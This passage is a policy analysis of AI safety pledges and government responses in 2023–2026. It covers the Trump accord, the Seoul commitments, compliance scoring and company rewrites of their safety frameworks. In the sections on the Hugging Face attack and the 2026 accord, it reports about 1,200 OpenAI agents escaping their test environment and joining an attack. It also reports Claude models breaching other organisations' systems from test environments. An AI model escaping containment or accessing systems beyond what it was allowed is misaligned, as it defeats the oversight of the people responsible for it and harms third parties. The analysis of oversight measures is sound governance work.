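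However, the administration had taken the cyber risk seriously. Nolan reports that in the two months before the employees' letter, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. These measures are weaker evidence that officials were worried about loss of control, which is harder to demonstrate. The company heads also stood to lose from some of their statements. Altman told Fortune that he would put off OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. This is decent evidence that he is sincere, though he could still be wrong about the size of the risk.

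### Slowing down without permission

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, objected that the companies could act on their own. His response to Altman and Amodei was "go ahead". If their unreleased models were frightening enough, he supported their decision to be responsible, but he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, because a damaging cyberattack by their products would expose them to huge liability claims.

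Sacks is right that any company can slow its own work, and some have done so. OpenAI paused some training after the July attack, and in November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But experts cited by Nolan say a company that slows down alone risks falling behind less cautious rivals.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would each rather both slow down than both race. Each still does better by racing, because it gains ground if its competitor slows and avoids losing customers, staff and investors if its competitor races. Both therefore race and get the outcome they like less. An agreement solves the problem only if each company can check that the other is keeping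 it, which is the purpose of Amodei's embedded evaluators.

Sacks's argument is stronger on liability, which could change these incentives. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to slow down even if its competitors don't. But no company can pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters. In his November essay, quoted by thezvi, Amodei argues for regulation in addition to liability and writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

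The companies lack an antitrust exemption for joint action. On 14 September Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day Chris Lehane, its policy chief, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction. Their lawyers rely almost entirely on public statements, and treat Amodei's mention of a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk. The suit may fail, but it shows that verbal support from the White House would not protect a joint slowdown from private lawsuits.

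### The split inside the White House

The administration was less united than Trump's posts suggest. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, a White House team had spent months negotiating greater oversight of AI and had consulted industry executives on an executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. In May, Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap the order in a last-minute call. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, were surprised and unhappy. Trump signed a different AI order on 2 June.

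Bessent was worried that cyberattacks using AI could severely disrupt the banking system. This concern is much narrower than human extinction, and it falls within a treasury secretary's job. Officials probably find it easier to act on the part of a warning that concerns something they are responsible for. The organisers of a broad call can't easily tailor it to each official, because they write one text for everyone.

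The split also makes influence harder to trace. Altman said on 29 July that he had already discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording of the employees' letter. Some officials may therefore have heard the request before the public did. The letter could have helped them argue against Sacks, but there is no record of anyone in the White House using it that way.

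### Testing whether a call caused a response

A government may act after a call for reasons unrelated to it. Three questions help to judge whether the call played a part: did officials cite it, does the action match the request, and was the policy already under way? The table applies these questions to two responses from 2023 and to the accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary.

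| Response | Did officials cite the call? | Does the action match the request? | Was the policy already under way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen's speech, September 2023 | Yes, word for word | Yes, since the extinction statement only asks for priority | In part: the EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021 |
| White House pledges from AI companies, July 2023 | Not in the announcement | Not the pause, but some smaller requests, such as watermarking | Yes: the White House had published principles for AI in 2022 |
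| White House accord, September 2026 | Trump referred to Amodei two weeks earlier, to reject his argument | Outside evaluation, but no limit on pace and no international effort | Yes: officials had worked on oversight since at least the spring |

A policy that matches a call may not have resulted from it. Politicians may quote a call because it supports something they have already decided to do. Von der Leyen, for example, had an AI law to promote, and the extinction statement lent her proposals some authority. Officials and signatories may also have read the same research or been advised by the same companies. But a policy already under way can still change direction or speed up after a call.

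Evaluation is where the accord most closely matches Amodei's proposals. The companies agreed to bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This resembles Amodei's first step, and in November he wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". But he wants evaluators to have employee-like access. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* notes that the accord doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The companies also promised to meet and set best practices, without any antitrust waiver.

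The accord has almost nothing in common with the employees' letter. The employees had asked for support for an international effort to build tools for slowing AI, but Trump called for "tremendous self-regulation" by American companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The hotline for reporting AI incidents that Washington and Beijing set up around Xi's state visit that month is closer to what the employees wanted, but only a small part of it.

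### Response lags and the Hugging Face attack

The pause letter was dated 22 March 2023, and the White House announced the first company pledges on 21 July, a response lag of 121 days. The letter from AI employees appeared on 28 July 2026, the date on MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), and the accord followed 63 days later, on 29 September.

By these figures, the Trump administration was almost twice as responsive as Biden's, which is hard to reconcile with its public statements. The result also depends on the starting point.

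| Response | Starting event | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 pledges | Pause letter, 22 March 2023 | 121 |
| July 2023 pledges | Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | 52 |
| September 2026 accord | OpenAI reveals the Hugging Face attack, 21 July 2026 | 70 |
| September 2026 accord | *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July 2026 | 63 |
| September 2026 accord | Amodei's essay, 12 September 2026 | 17 |

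The short lag in the last figure can easily exaggerate Amodei's influence. By then, people were publishing letters and essays on AI so often that almost any government action would have followed one within weeks. The lag also runs only to the public announcement, and officials may have decided much earlier. In 2023, for example, Sunak discussed existential threats with three future signatories of the extinction statement six days before it came out.

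A call and a government's response can also have the same cause. In 2026, the obvious candidate for a shared cause is the Hugging Face attack. According to Holland & Knight, roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, and hundreds of them took part in the attack. OpenAI slowed its development work afterwards.

The attack explains some of the accord's wording better than either call does. The companies promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which closely describes what had gone wrong. The administration also has a record of reacting to events. According to Axios, it took on its new gatekeeper role after Anthropic revealed in April that an unreleased model could find and exploit long-hidden software flaws. By contrast, when Anthropic called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June, before the attack, the White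 House did not take up the idea.

But the attack and the calls partly overlap as explanations. The employees published their letter a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and Amodei cites the attack in his essay. An incident can make officials feel that they have to act without knowing what to do, and a call can suggest an action.

The timing also counts against the attack as the whole explanation. OpenAI had disclosed it almost eight weeks before Trump dismissed the need for guardrails on 14 September, and he signed the accord only 15 days after that. In between, the heads of the leading companies had publicly agreed that AI needed to slow down, and Trump's position had come to look isolated abroad. The order of events fits fairly well with a reading in which the attack created the pressure, Amodei's essay made it harder to ignore, and the White House chose a response that let it avoid a law,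 a waiver and any limit on pace.

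## How governments turn warnings into company pledges

The White House accord of September 2026 is a brokered pledge, meaning a voluntary pledge that a government negotiated, hosted or announced. Three earlier brokered pledges address many of the same issues. The Biden White House obtained commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023 and from eight more that September. Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese trade body housed in a state research institute, published safety commitments that 17 companies had signed. No legislature voted on any of these four pledges, and none of them includes a penalty.

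### Drafting and invitations

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, thought of the 2026 accord less than a week before Trump signed it. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea came out of a conversation at the state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (NDTV, 2026). He then talked to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about principles that the big companies could accept, and sent a draft to other executives before their lunch with Trump on 29 September. Huang gathered support for the draft. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) adds that Politico confirmed the story with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration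 officials had helped shape the text.

The White House therefore seems to have adopted a response that industry offered it. Johnson had already said he wanted the companies to lead on safety, and the accord let them do so. The accord's chief architect ran Meta, whose leaders had not signed the 2023 extinction statement, the best-known warning about AI risk.

Officials probably took more of the initiative in 2023. Vice President Harris met the heads of four companies in May, and the White House announced the first commitments 78 days later. In Seoul, the drafters started from the American list and added to it. The Chinese text came from the industry alliance, whose host institute answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It is debatable whether the government brokered that text, because no minister announced it, but a trade body this close to a ministry is unlikely to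 have published it without official approval.

The government also decides which companies to invite, usually starting with the largest. The July 2023 group was Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024, after launching its own AI product. This choice can cause resentment. On 4 August 2026 the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI labs were unhappy that the resulting rulebook was private.

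### What the drafters leave vague

An agreement that has to suit many competitors tends to be vague where they would disagree. In 2023 the companies promised outside testing, but KSL's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others agree to AI safeguards* pointed out the same day that they had not said who would do it or who would hold them to account. The 2026 accord has nearly the same gap. It leaves open who chooses the auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it prescribes no single testing method.

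The 2023 commitments were vague and gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough. For example, a company could claim to have met the commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams" by hiring one more person. To grade the signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats.

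### Announcing the pledge, and declining to sign

The government usually announces the pledges, which gives it credit for acting and gives the companies an official endorsement. Trump went further by signing the accord himself and posting it on Truth Social, although the companies are responsible for all four of its layers of control. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Zuckerberg and Amodei were more modest, each calling the accord a start.

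Six people signed for the companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times lists several others who came to the lunch but did not sign: Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir.

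Declining the accord carried no formal penalty, and its later deadlines apply only to the six signatories. A company that stays out does miss the meetings where the signatories set standards, which could matter if those standards ever become law. Microsoft and Amazon had signed both the 2023 commitments and the Seoul text, so they evidently don't object to pledges in general. Apple joined the 2023 commitments in 2024, which suggests that a company can wait a year and join on the same terms.

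### The four texts compared

| Clause | White House, July and September 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Chinese alliance, December 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 companies, then 8 more; Apple in 2024 | 16 companies at launch, from the US, Europe, the Middle East and Asia | 17 Chinese companies at launch | 6 companies and the president |
| Scope | Future models more powerful than a stated benchmark | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones | AI development in general, with no frontier cut-off | Companies training and deploying frontier models |
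| Duties | Eight commitments on testing, security and public trust | The 2023 practices, plus a published safety framework | Safety teams, testing before release, data and infrastructure security, openness, safety research | Internal controls, internal checking team, outside auditor, board committee |
| Point at which a company must stop | None | Yes, but each company sets its own | None | None |
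| Reporting | Public reports on models' abilities, limits and safety tests | Public framework by the next summit, with exceptions for secrecy | Disclosure of safety practices and models' limits | Reports to a committee of the company's own board |
| Penalty | None | None | None | None |

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) limits the commitments that mention particular models to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. These commitments therefore covered no model already on sale, a narrower scope than the headlines suggested. The think tank CNAS (2023) highlighted this clause in its commentary three days later.

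The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), written for the September group of companies, covers new models that are more powerful overall than the company's own most advanced model. The July version covered only models more powerful than every model already released, including GPT-4. The change matters for companies behind the leaders, such as Cohere, whose new models would not have been covered in July unless they surpassed GPT-4 and all other released models. Neither version covers a new model that is cheaper or more specialised but no more powerful overall.

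The eight commitments of 2023 fall under safety, security and trust. On safety, companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and to share what they learn about dangers with governments and each other. On security, they agreed to protect unreleased model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model, and to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The trust commitments cover labels for AI-made audio and images, public reports on each model, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

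The signatories at Seoul listed almost all of these as existing good practice. They then made the more demanding promise that each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses severe risks, at what point it would consider them intolerable, and what it would do if a model reached that point.

The Chinese companies' promises resemble the ones American companies made in 2023, and both include red-teaming before release. But the Chinese promises were a smaller step, because China already had binding rules that required a security assessment before many AI services reached the public.

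The 2026 accord covers fewer subjects than the 2023 text, with nothing on watermarks or climate change, and concentrates on whether a company's controls work. The companies must monitor a model's abilities and alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers intend, "during training and deployment" (Infosecurity Magazine). An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems, an outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent board committee receives reports from both. Including training is an improvement on the 2023 text, which concentrated on testing models before release. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test, and Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments.

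IANS, an Indian news agency, quotes the accord's opening principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This wording suits companies that do not want to coordinate their pace of development, and it also lets them avoid the antitrust problem.

Of the four pledges, only the Seoul text includes a point at which a company must stop. A company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. This comes closest to the pause letter, but the letter set the same threshold, GPT-4, for every company. Under the Seoul text, each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and can revise them later. A company with high thresholds might never have to stop. Under the 2026 accord, a company whose auditor finds a serious fault has to fix it, but doesn't have to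 suspend training or withdraw the model in the meantime.

The 2026 accord is weaker on public reporting than the 2023 commitments. None of its four layers requires a company to publish an auditor's findings or send them to the government. In 2023 companies agreed to publish information about their models, though Wang and colleagues stress that they did not promise to report on how they were keeping the other commitments, and that the White House created no way to monitor them. The Seoul signatories promised to publish information on how they carried out their commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit.

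### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the 2026 accord "morally binding", without defining the phrase, and compared it to a constitution. In the same remarks, he said the companies "understand that they have to self-police" and that about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise" (WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026)). The phrase "morally binding" most naturally means that a company that breaks its word will face criticism from the president and its peers but no legal action. The comparison with a constitution fits this reading poorly, since courts enforce constitutions.

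Lawyers disagreed in 2023 about whether American consumer law could be used to penalise companies that broke their pledges. Four days after the July announcement, a law firm's note, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023), argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could enforce the commitments. But Furchtgott-Roth and Arner wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation* that a sceptical judge might wonder how the FTC could enforce a voluntary agreement to which it was not a party, when Congress had given it no authority over the subject.

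Their objection is sound against enforcing the agreement as a contract. It is weaker against a deception case, because the FTC would be punishing a false public statement and would not need to be a party to the agreement. But the FTC would have to prove the statement false, which is nearly impossible when a company has promised only "robust internal controls." It is easy to check whether a company hired an auditor by a promised date, so the dates that the companies accepted in December may have given the accord more legal weight than it had when Trump signed it.

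### The December 2026 deadlines

Trump signed the accord without any timeline. In October he set up a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is called the Super Intelligence Force, after the term he had ordered agencies to use for AI. At its first meeting the group commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and planned a system for companies to warn the government of hacks and security breaches. It did not discuss new laws, according to UA.News' *Trump task force to commission report on AI risks*. It has 120 days to report to Trump, and its charter reportedly includes considering whether the law should require companies to report such incidents (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

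On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, members of the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates. The White House published the dates that evening on one of its X accounts. The table is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a safety-monitoring team of its own staff, take on an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
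| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into force, and try to convene an independent board committee on compliance with the accord |

The companies "committed to" the minimum standards, but they only "will aim to" have the board committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own standards, so auditors would be checking standards written by the company that pays them. An auditor hired in December would also have to wait a month for those standards. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

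The deadlines are still the accord's most concrete result. Anyone who learns whether a company has hired an auditor can tell whether it met the deadline. Most of the 2023 commitments had no such clear test. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, whose agency polices false promises, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the meeting, so he knows what the companies agreed to.

### The case for pledges

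The best argument for brokered pledges is speed. The 2026 accord took days to draft and sign, and the slower talks of 2023 took less than three months. The EU began work on its AI Act in 2021 and passed it in 2024. When a warning concerns systems that companies will train within the year, a weak pledge may be more useful than a stronger law passed later, provided the pledge does not replace the law.

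A pledge is also easier to correct than a law. The White House changed the scope clause within eight weeks, between July and September 2023, while a legislature would have needed to pass an amendment to fix the same mistake. Wang and colleagues add that companies can try different ways of meeting a voluntary commitment and aim for something other than the lowest legal risk. The same commitments can also work in countries with very different legal systems. Zhipu, a Chinese company, signed at Seoul alongside American competitors, though neither country's government could have imposed a rule on the other's companies.

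Pledges can also produce agreement on terms. Red-teaming and protection of model weights were specialist practices in early 2023, but by the end of 2024 companies on three continents had pledged to adopt them. Legislators drafting a law can start with practices the industry has already called reasonable, which makes it harder for the industry to call them impossible.

Some supporters go further and argue that self-regulation is better than law. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* argues that nobody in government can or should try to work out which rules are feasible, so the companies must do it together. The companies know their own systems best, but they also know which rules would cost them most. Governments have dealt with this imbalance in knowledge in banking and aviation by hiring specialists, and Britain has done the same for AI with its testing institute.

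### The case against pledges

Wang and colleagues note that, without a penalty, a company can decline to take part, sign and do nothing, do only part of what it promised, or act in a way that nobody outside can verify. Signing may also create a false impression of significant action. Even a company with good intentions has a reason to do less if protecting model weights properly is expensive, because its less careful competitors avoid that cost.

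A pledge may also record only what companies were already doing. WBOI notes that the 2026 signatories were already taking some of the accord's measures in some form, or had previously promised them. This is especially likely when one of the companies drafts the initial text, since a company has little reason to propose a duty it would struggle to meet. Such a pledge still has some use, because a company that later drops a practice breaks its own published promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after signing, what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether they had changed anything.

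The more serious objection is that pledges postpone legislation. City Journal quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor, who writes that companies govern themselves voluntarily "in part to stave off federal or state intervention". He presents this as an advantage of self-regulation, but critics fear it. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns that governments that treat soft law as permanent could end up with "a decade of voluntary commitments" and no enforceable accountability. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, similarly complained that Trump's task force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress.

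The evidence on whether pledges delay regulation is mixed. In July 2023 the Biden administration said it was already preparing an executive order, and the companies intended their commitments to last only until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The order followed in October, so the commitments did not obviously delay it, though Congress passed no general AI law. In 2026 the signatories wrote only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. They also promised to carry out the controls whether or not the law requires them. This is reassuring about their intentions but gives Congress less reason to act quickly.

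Whether a pledge delays a law seems to depend on what the government does after the announcement. The Biden White House used its pledge as a stopgap while it wrote a rule. Trump has said since September that the companies should police themselves, and a government with that view can point to the accord whenever someone asks for a law.

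## Whether companies keep their pledges

A government that relies on a pledge instead of a law needs to know whether companies are keeping it. Most AI pledges don't require companies to report, so outsiders depend on what companies publish or agree to tell them. A year after the first White House commitments, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six answered. According to Wang and colleagues, the replies showed progress on red-teaming and watermarking but much less on sharing information.

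An auditor with access to a company could learn more. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) compares several methods. A reviewer could grade each promise as written, but people can interpret a vague promise in many ways. Or the company could turn its promises into specific internal controls, as financial firms do, and the reviewer could check those. Specific controls are easier to verify, but the company or a firm it hires designs them, as will probably happen under the 2026 accord.

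### Scoring the White House commitments

In the most thorough check so far, from August 2025, Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the White House commitments on 30 yes-or-no questions. They took the wording of the questions directly from the commitments and wrote criteria for passing each one. To pass on "empowering trust and safety teams", for example, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed this question.

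The researchers accepted only material that a company had itself published by the end of 2024, which ruled out press reports, leaks and outside analysis. They searched by hand, then used an AI search tool to find anything they had missed. For questions about a particular model, they judged the company on its flagship. Two researchers separately answered all 480 yes-or-no questions and agreed on 363. The whole team settled the other 117. Disagreement on almost a quarter of the questions is a high rate, which the researchers attribute mostly to the wording of the commitments and uneven company documents.

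The average score was 53% and the median 50%.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that joined that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the early signatories were already doing. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. This is partly a result of the scoring method, because forum membership was the main way to earn a point for sharing information about risks.

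| Commitment | Questions | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% | 10 |

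The top score is misleading because half of the companies made no audio or image models and so passed the four watermarking questions automatically. Without those questions, the overall average would fall to about 47%. Companies did best on promises that also helped them sell their products. All 16 published descriptions of what their models can do, but none met the promise to help citizens understand the technology.

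Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the question about sharing information with the government, because both had agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

### One commitment worked through: model weights

In the lowest-scoring commitment, the companies promised to limit access to model weights to people who need it for their jobs, to run a programme for detecting insider threats, and to keep the weights in a secure environment. Wang and colleagues made each of these a separate question. Anthropic passed on security practices and insider threats but not on access, scoring two out of three, or 67%. OpenAI and Microsoft also scored 67%, as both described a secure research environment with access controls but neither described an insider-threat programme. Google and Amazon passed one question each, and Meta passed none.

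Anthropic missed the point because the researchers found no public document describing the limits on access to its models. That surely doesn't mean any employee can copy them, since a company may have good security reasons not to publish such a document. The study's main limitation is that it measures what companies disclose rather than what they do.

The method can also give companies too much credit. Wang and colleagues counted a constructive step even when a company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta earned the point on protecting children for its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They did reject some of the companies' claims. Salesforce, for example, cited its programme for rewarding people who find security flaws, but had not said that the programme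 covers its AI systems.

The published results are also inconsistent about Palantir. The text lists it among 11 companies that scored zero on weight security, but the detailed tables give it full marks. This discrepancy accounts for the difference between the paper's two averages, 17% and 23%. The scores are still a fairly good guide to which companies are open about their practices. A low score is a reason to question a company, but not enough to accuse it of breaking its pledges.

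### The Seoul safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm Freshfields, the frameworks' risk thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Anthropic had published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so these three only needed to keep them up to date.

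The number of signatories had grown from 16 to 20 by the French summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted 12 published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Six signatories had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung had published documents of other kinds, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which tracks the frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also reports that eight of the 20 had missed their commitment, including all three Chinese signatories. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

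Publishing a framework is only the minimum. Stelling and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. A company that copied the best clause on every criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting what others already do. The Future of Life Institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute organised the pause letter, so it isn't neutral, but its grades for the frameworks mostly agree with SaferAI's scores.

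| Company | Score from Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Safety framework grade from the Future of Life Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Amazon, Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded |
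| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- |
| Mistral | No framework | F |

The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The low scores partly reflect a demanding comparison with industries such as nuclear power, which has had decades to develop its rules. But the frameworks are weak on what the Seoul text required. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept in terms an outsider could verify. Most used words such as "severe" without defining them. The median score was 6% on measures against loss of control, the risk that prompted most of the calls to governments.

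Stelling and colleagues graded only the written promises, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework. xAI, for instance, promised to share its evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where companies normally publish such results.

Evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks comes mainly from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented", but relies on Anthropic's own survey response. Some survey answers were candid. OpenAI, which had full marks from Wang and colleagues for information sharing, reported that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents.

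### The G7 code and the OECD questionnaire

The G7 group of large democracies tried to solve the reporting problem through its Hiroshima AI Process, which produced an international code of conduct in 2023 for organisations developing advanced AI. The code has 11 commitments on subjects such as risk management, data protection, security and transparency. Companies had individually signed the White House text but not this code, so at first there was no list of participants to check.

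In February 2025 a reporting framework filled part of this gap. Participating companies answer a long questionnaire on seven areas of safety and governance, including how they assess risk, secure their models and manage incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers in full on its website, so outsiders can compare them without searching through blog posts and model cards as Wang and colleagues had to.

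Companies answer the questionnaire voluntarily and describe their own practice. Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed substantive reports. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although they are based in G7 countries, and neither had the three Chinese companies. The three that filed were already the most open of the nine, so the questionnaire has probably made them easier to compare but added little information about the others.

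### Companies rewriting their own policies

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do alone from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

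Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models were available before they finished. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It gave the example of a security standard against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible".

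The ambiguity is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds but a weaker reason to drop the promise to stop, because a company that is unsure whether a model is dangerous can treat it as dangerous, as Anthropic says it had been doing. Anthropic's main argument is about competition, which is a serious concern but one that every company can raise about the others. It writes in the policy that if a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME more bluntly, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

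Anthropic replaced the pause with public goals, which it will grade itself on, and risk reports every three to six months, some with outside review. It also made some commitments that apply only if competitors do the same. By the end of May it had issued three more versions of the policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists a fourth.

Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its reasoning at length. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed it among the ways Anthropic had fallen short. In a reply reproduced by thezvi, Amodei defended the company's overall record, noting that it had kept its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026 at real commercial cost. Anthropic also delayed training in November, months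 after it had dropped the promise to stop. A company's written policy is therefore an imperfect guide to its conduct, even when the policy becomes weaker.

OpenAI added a similar condition in its April 2025 revision. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI began rewriting the framework again in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and after it found that an upcoming system might have reached a critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

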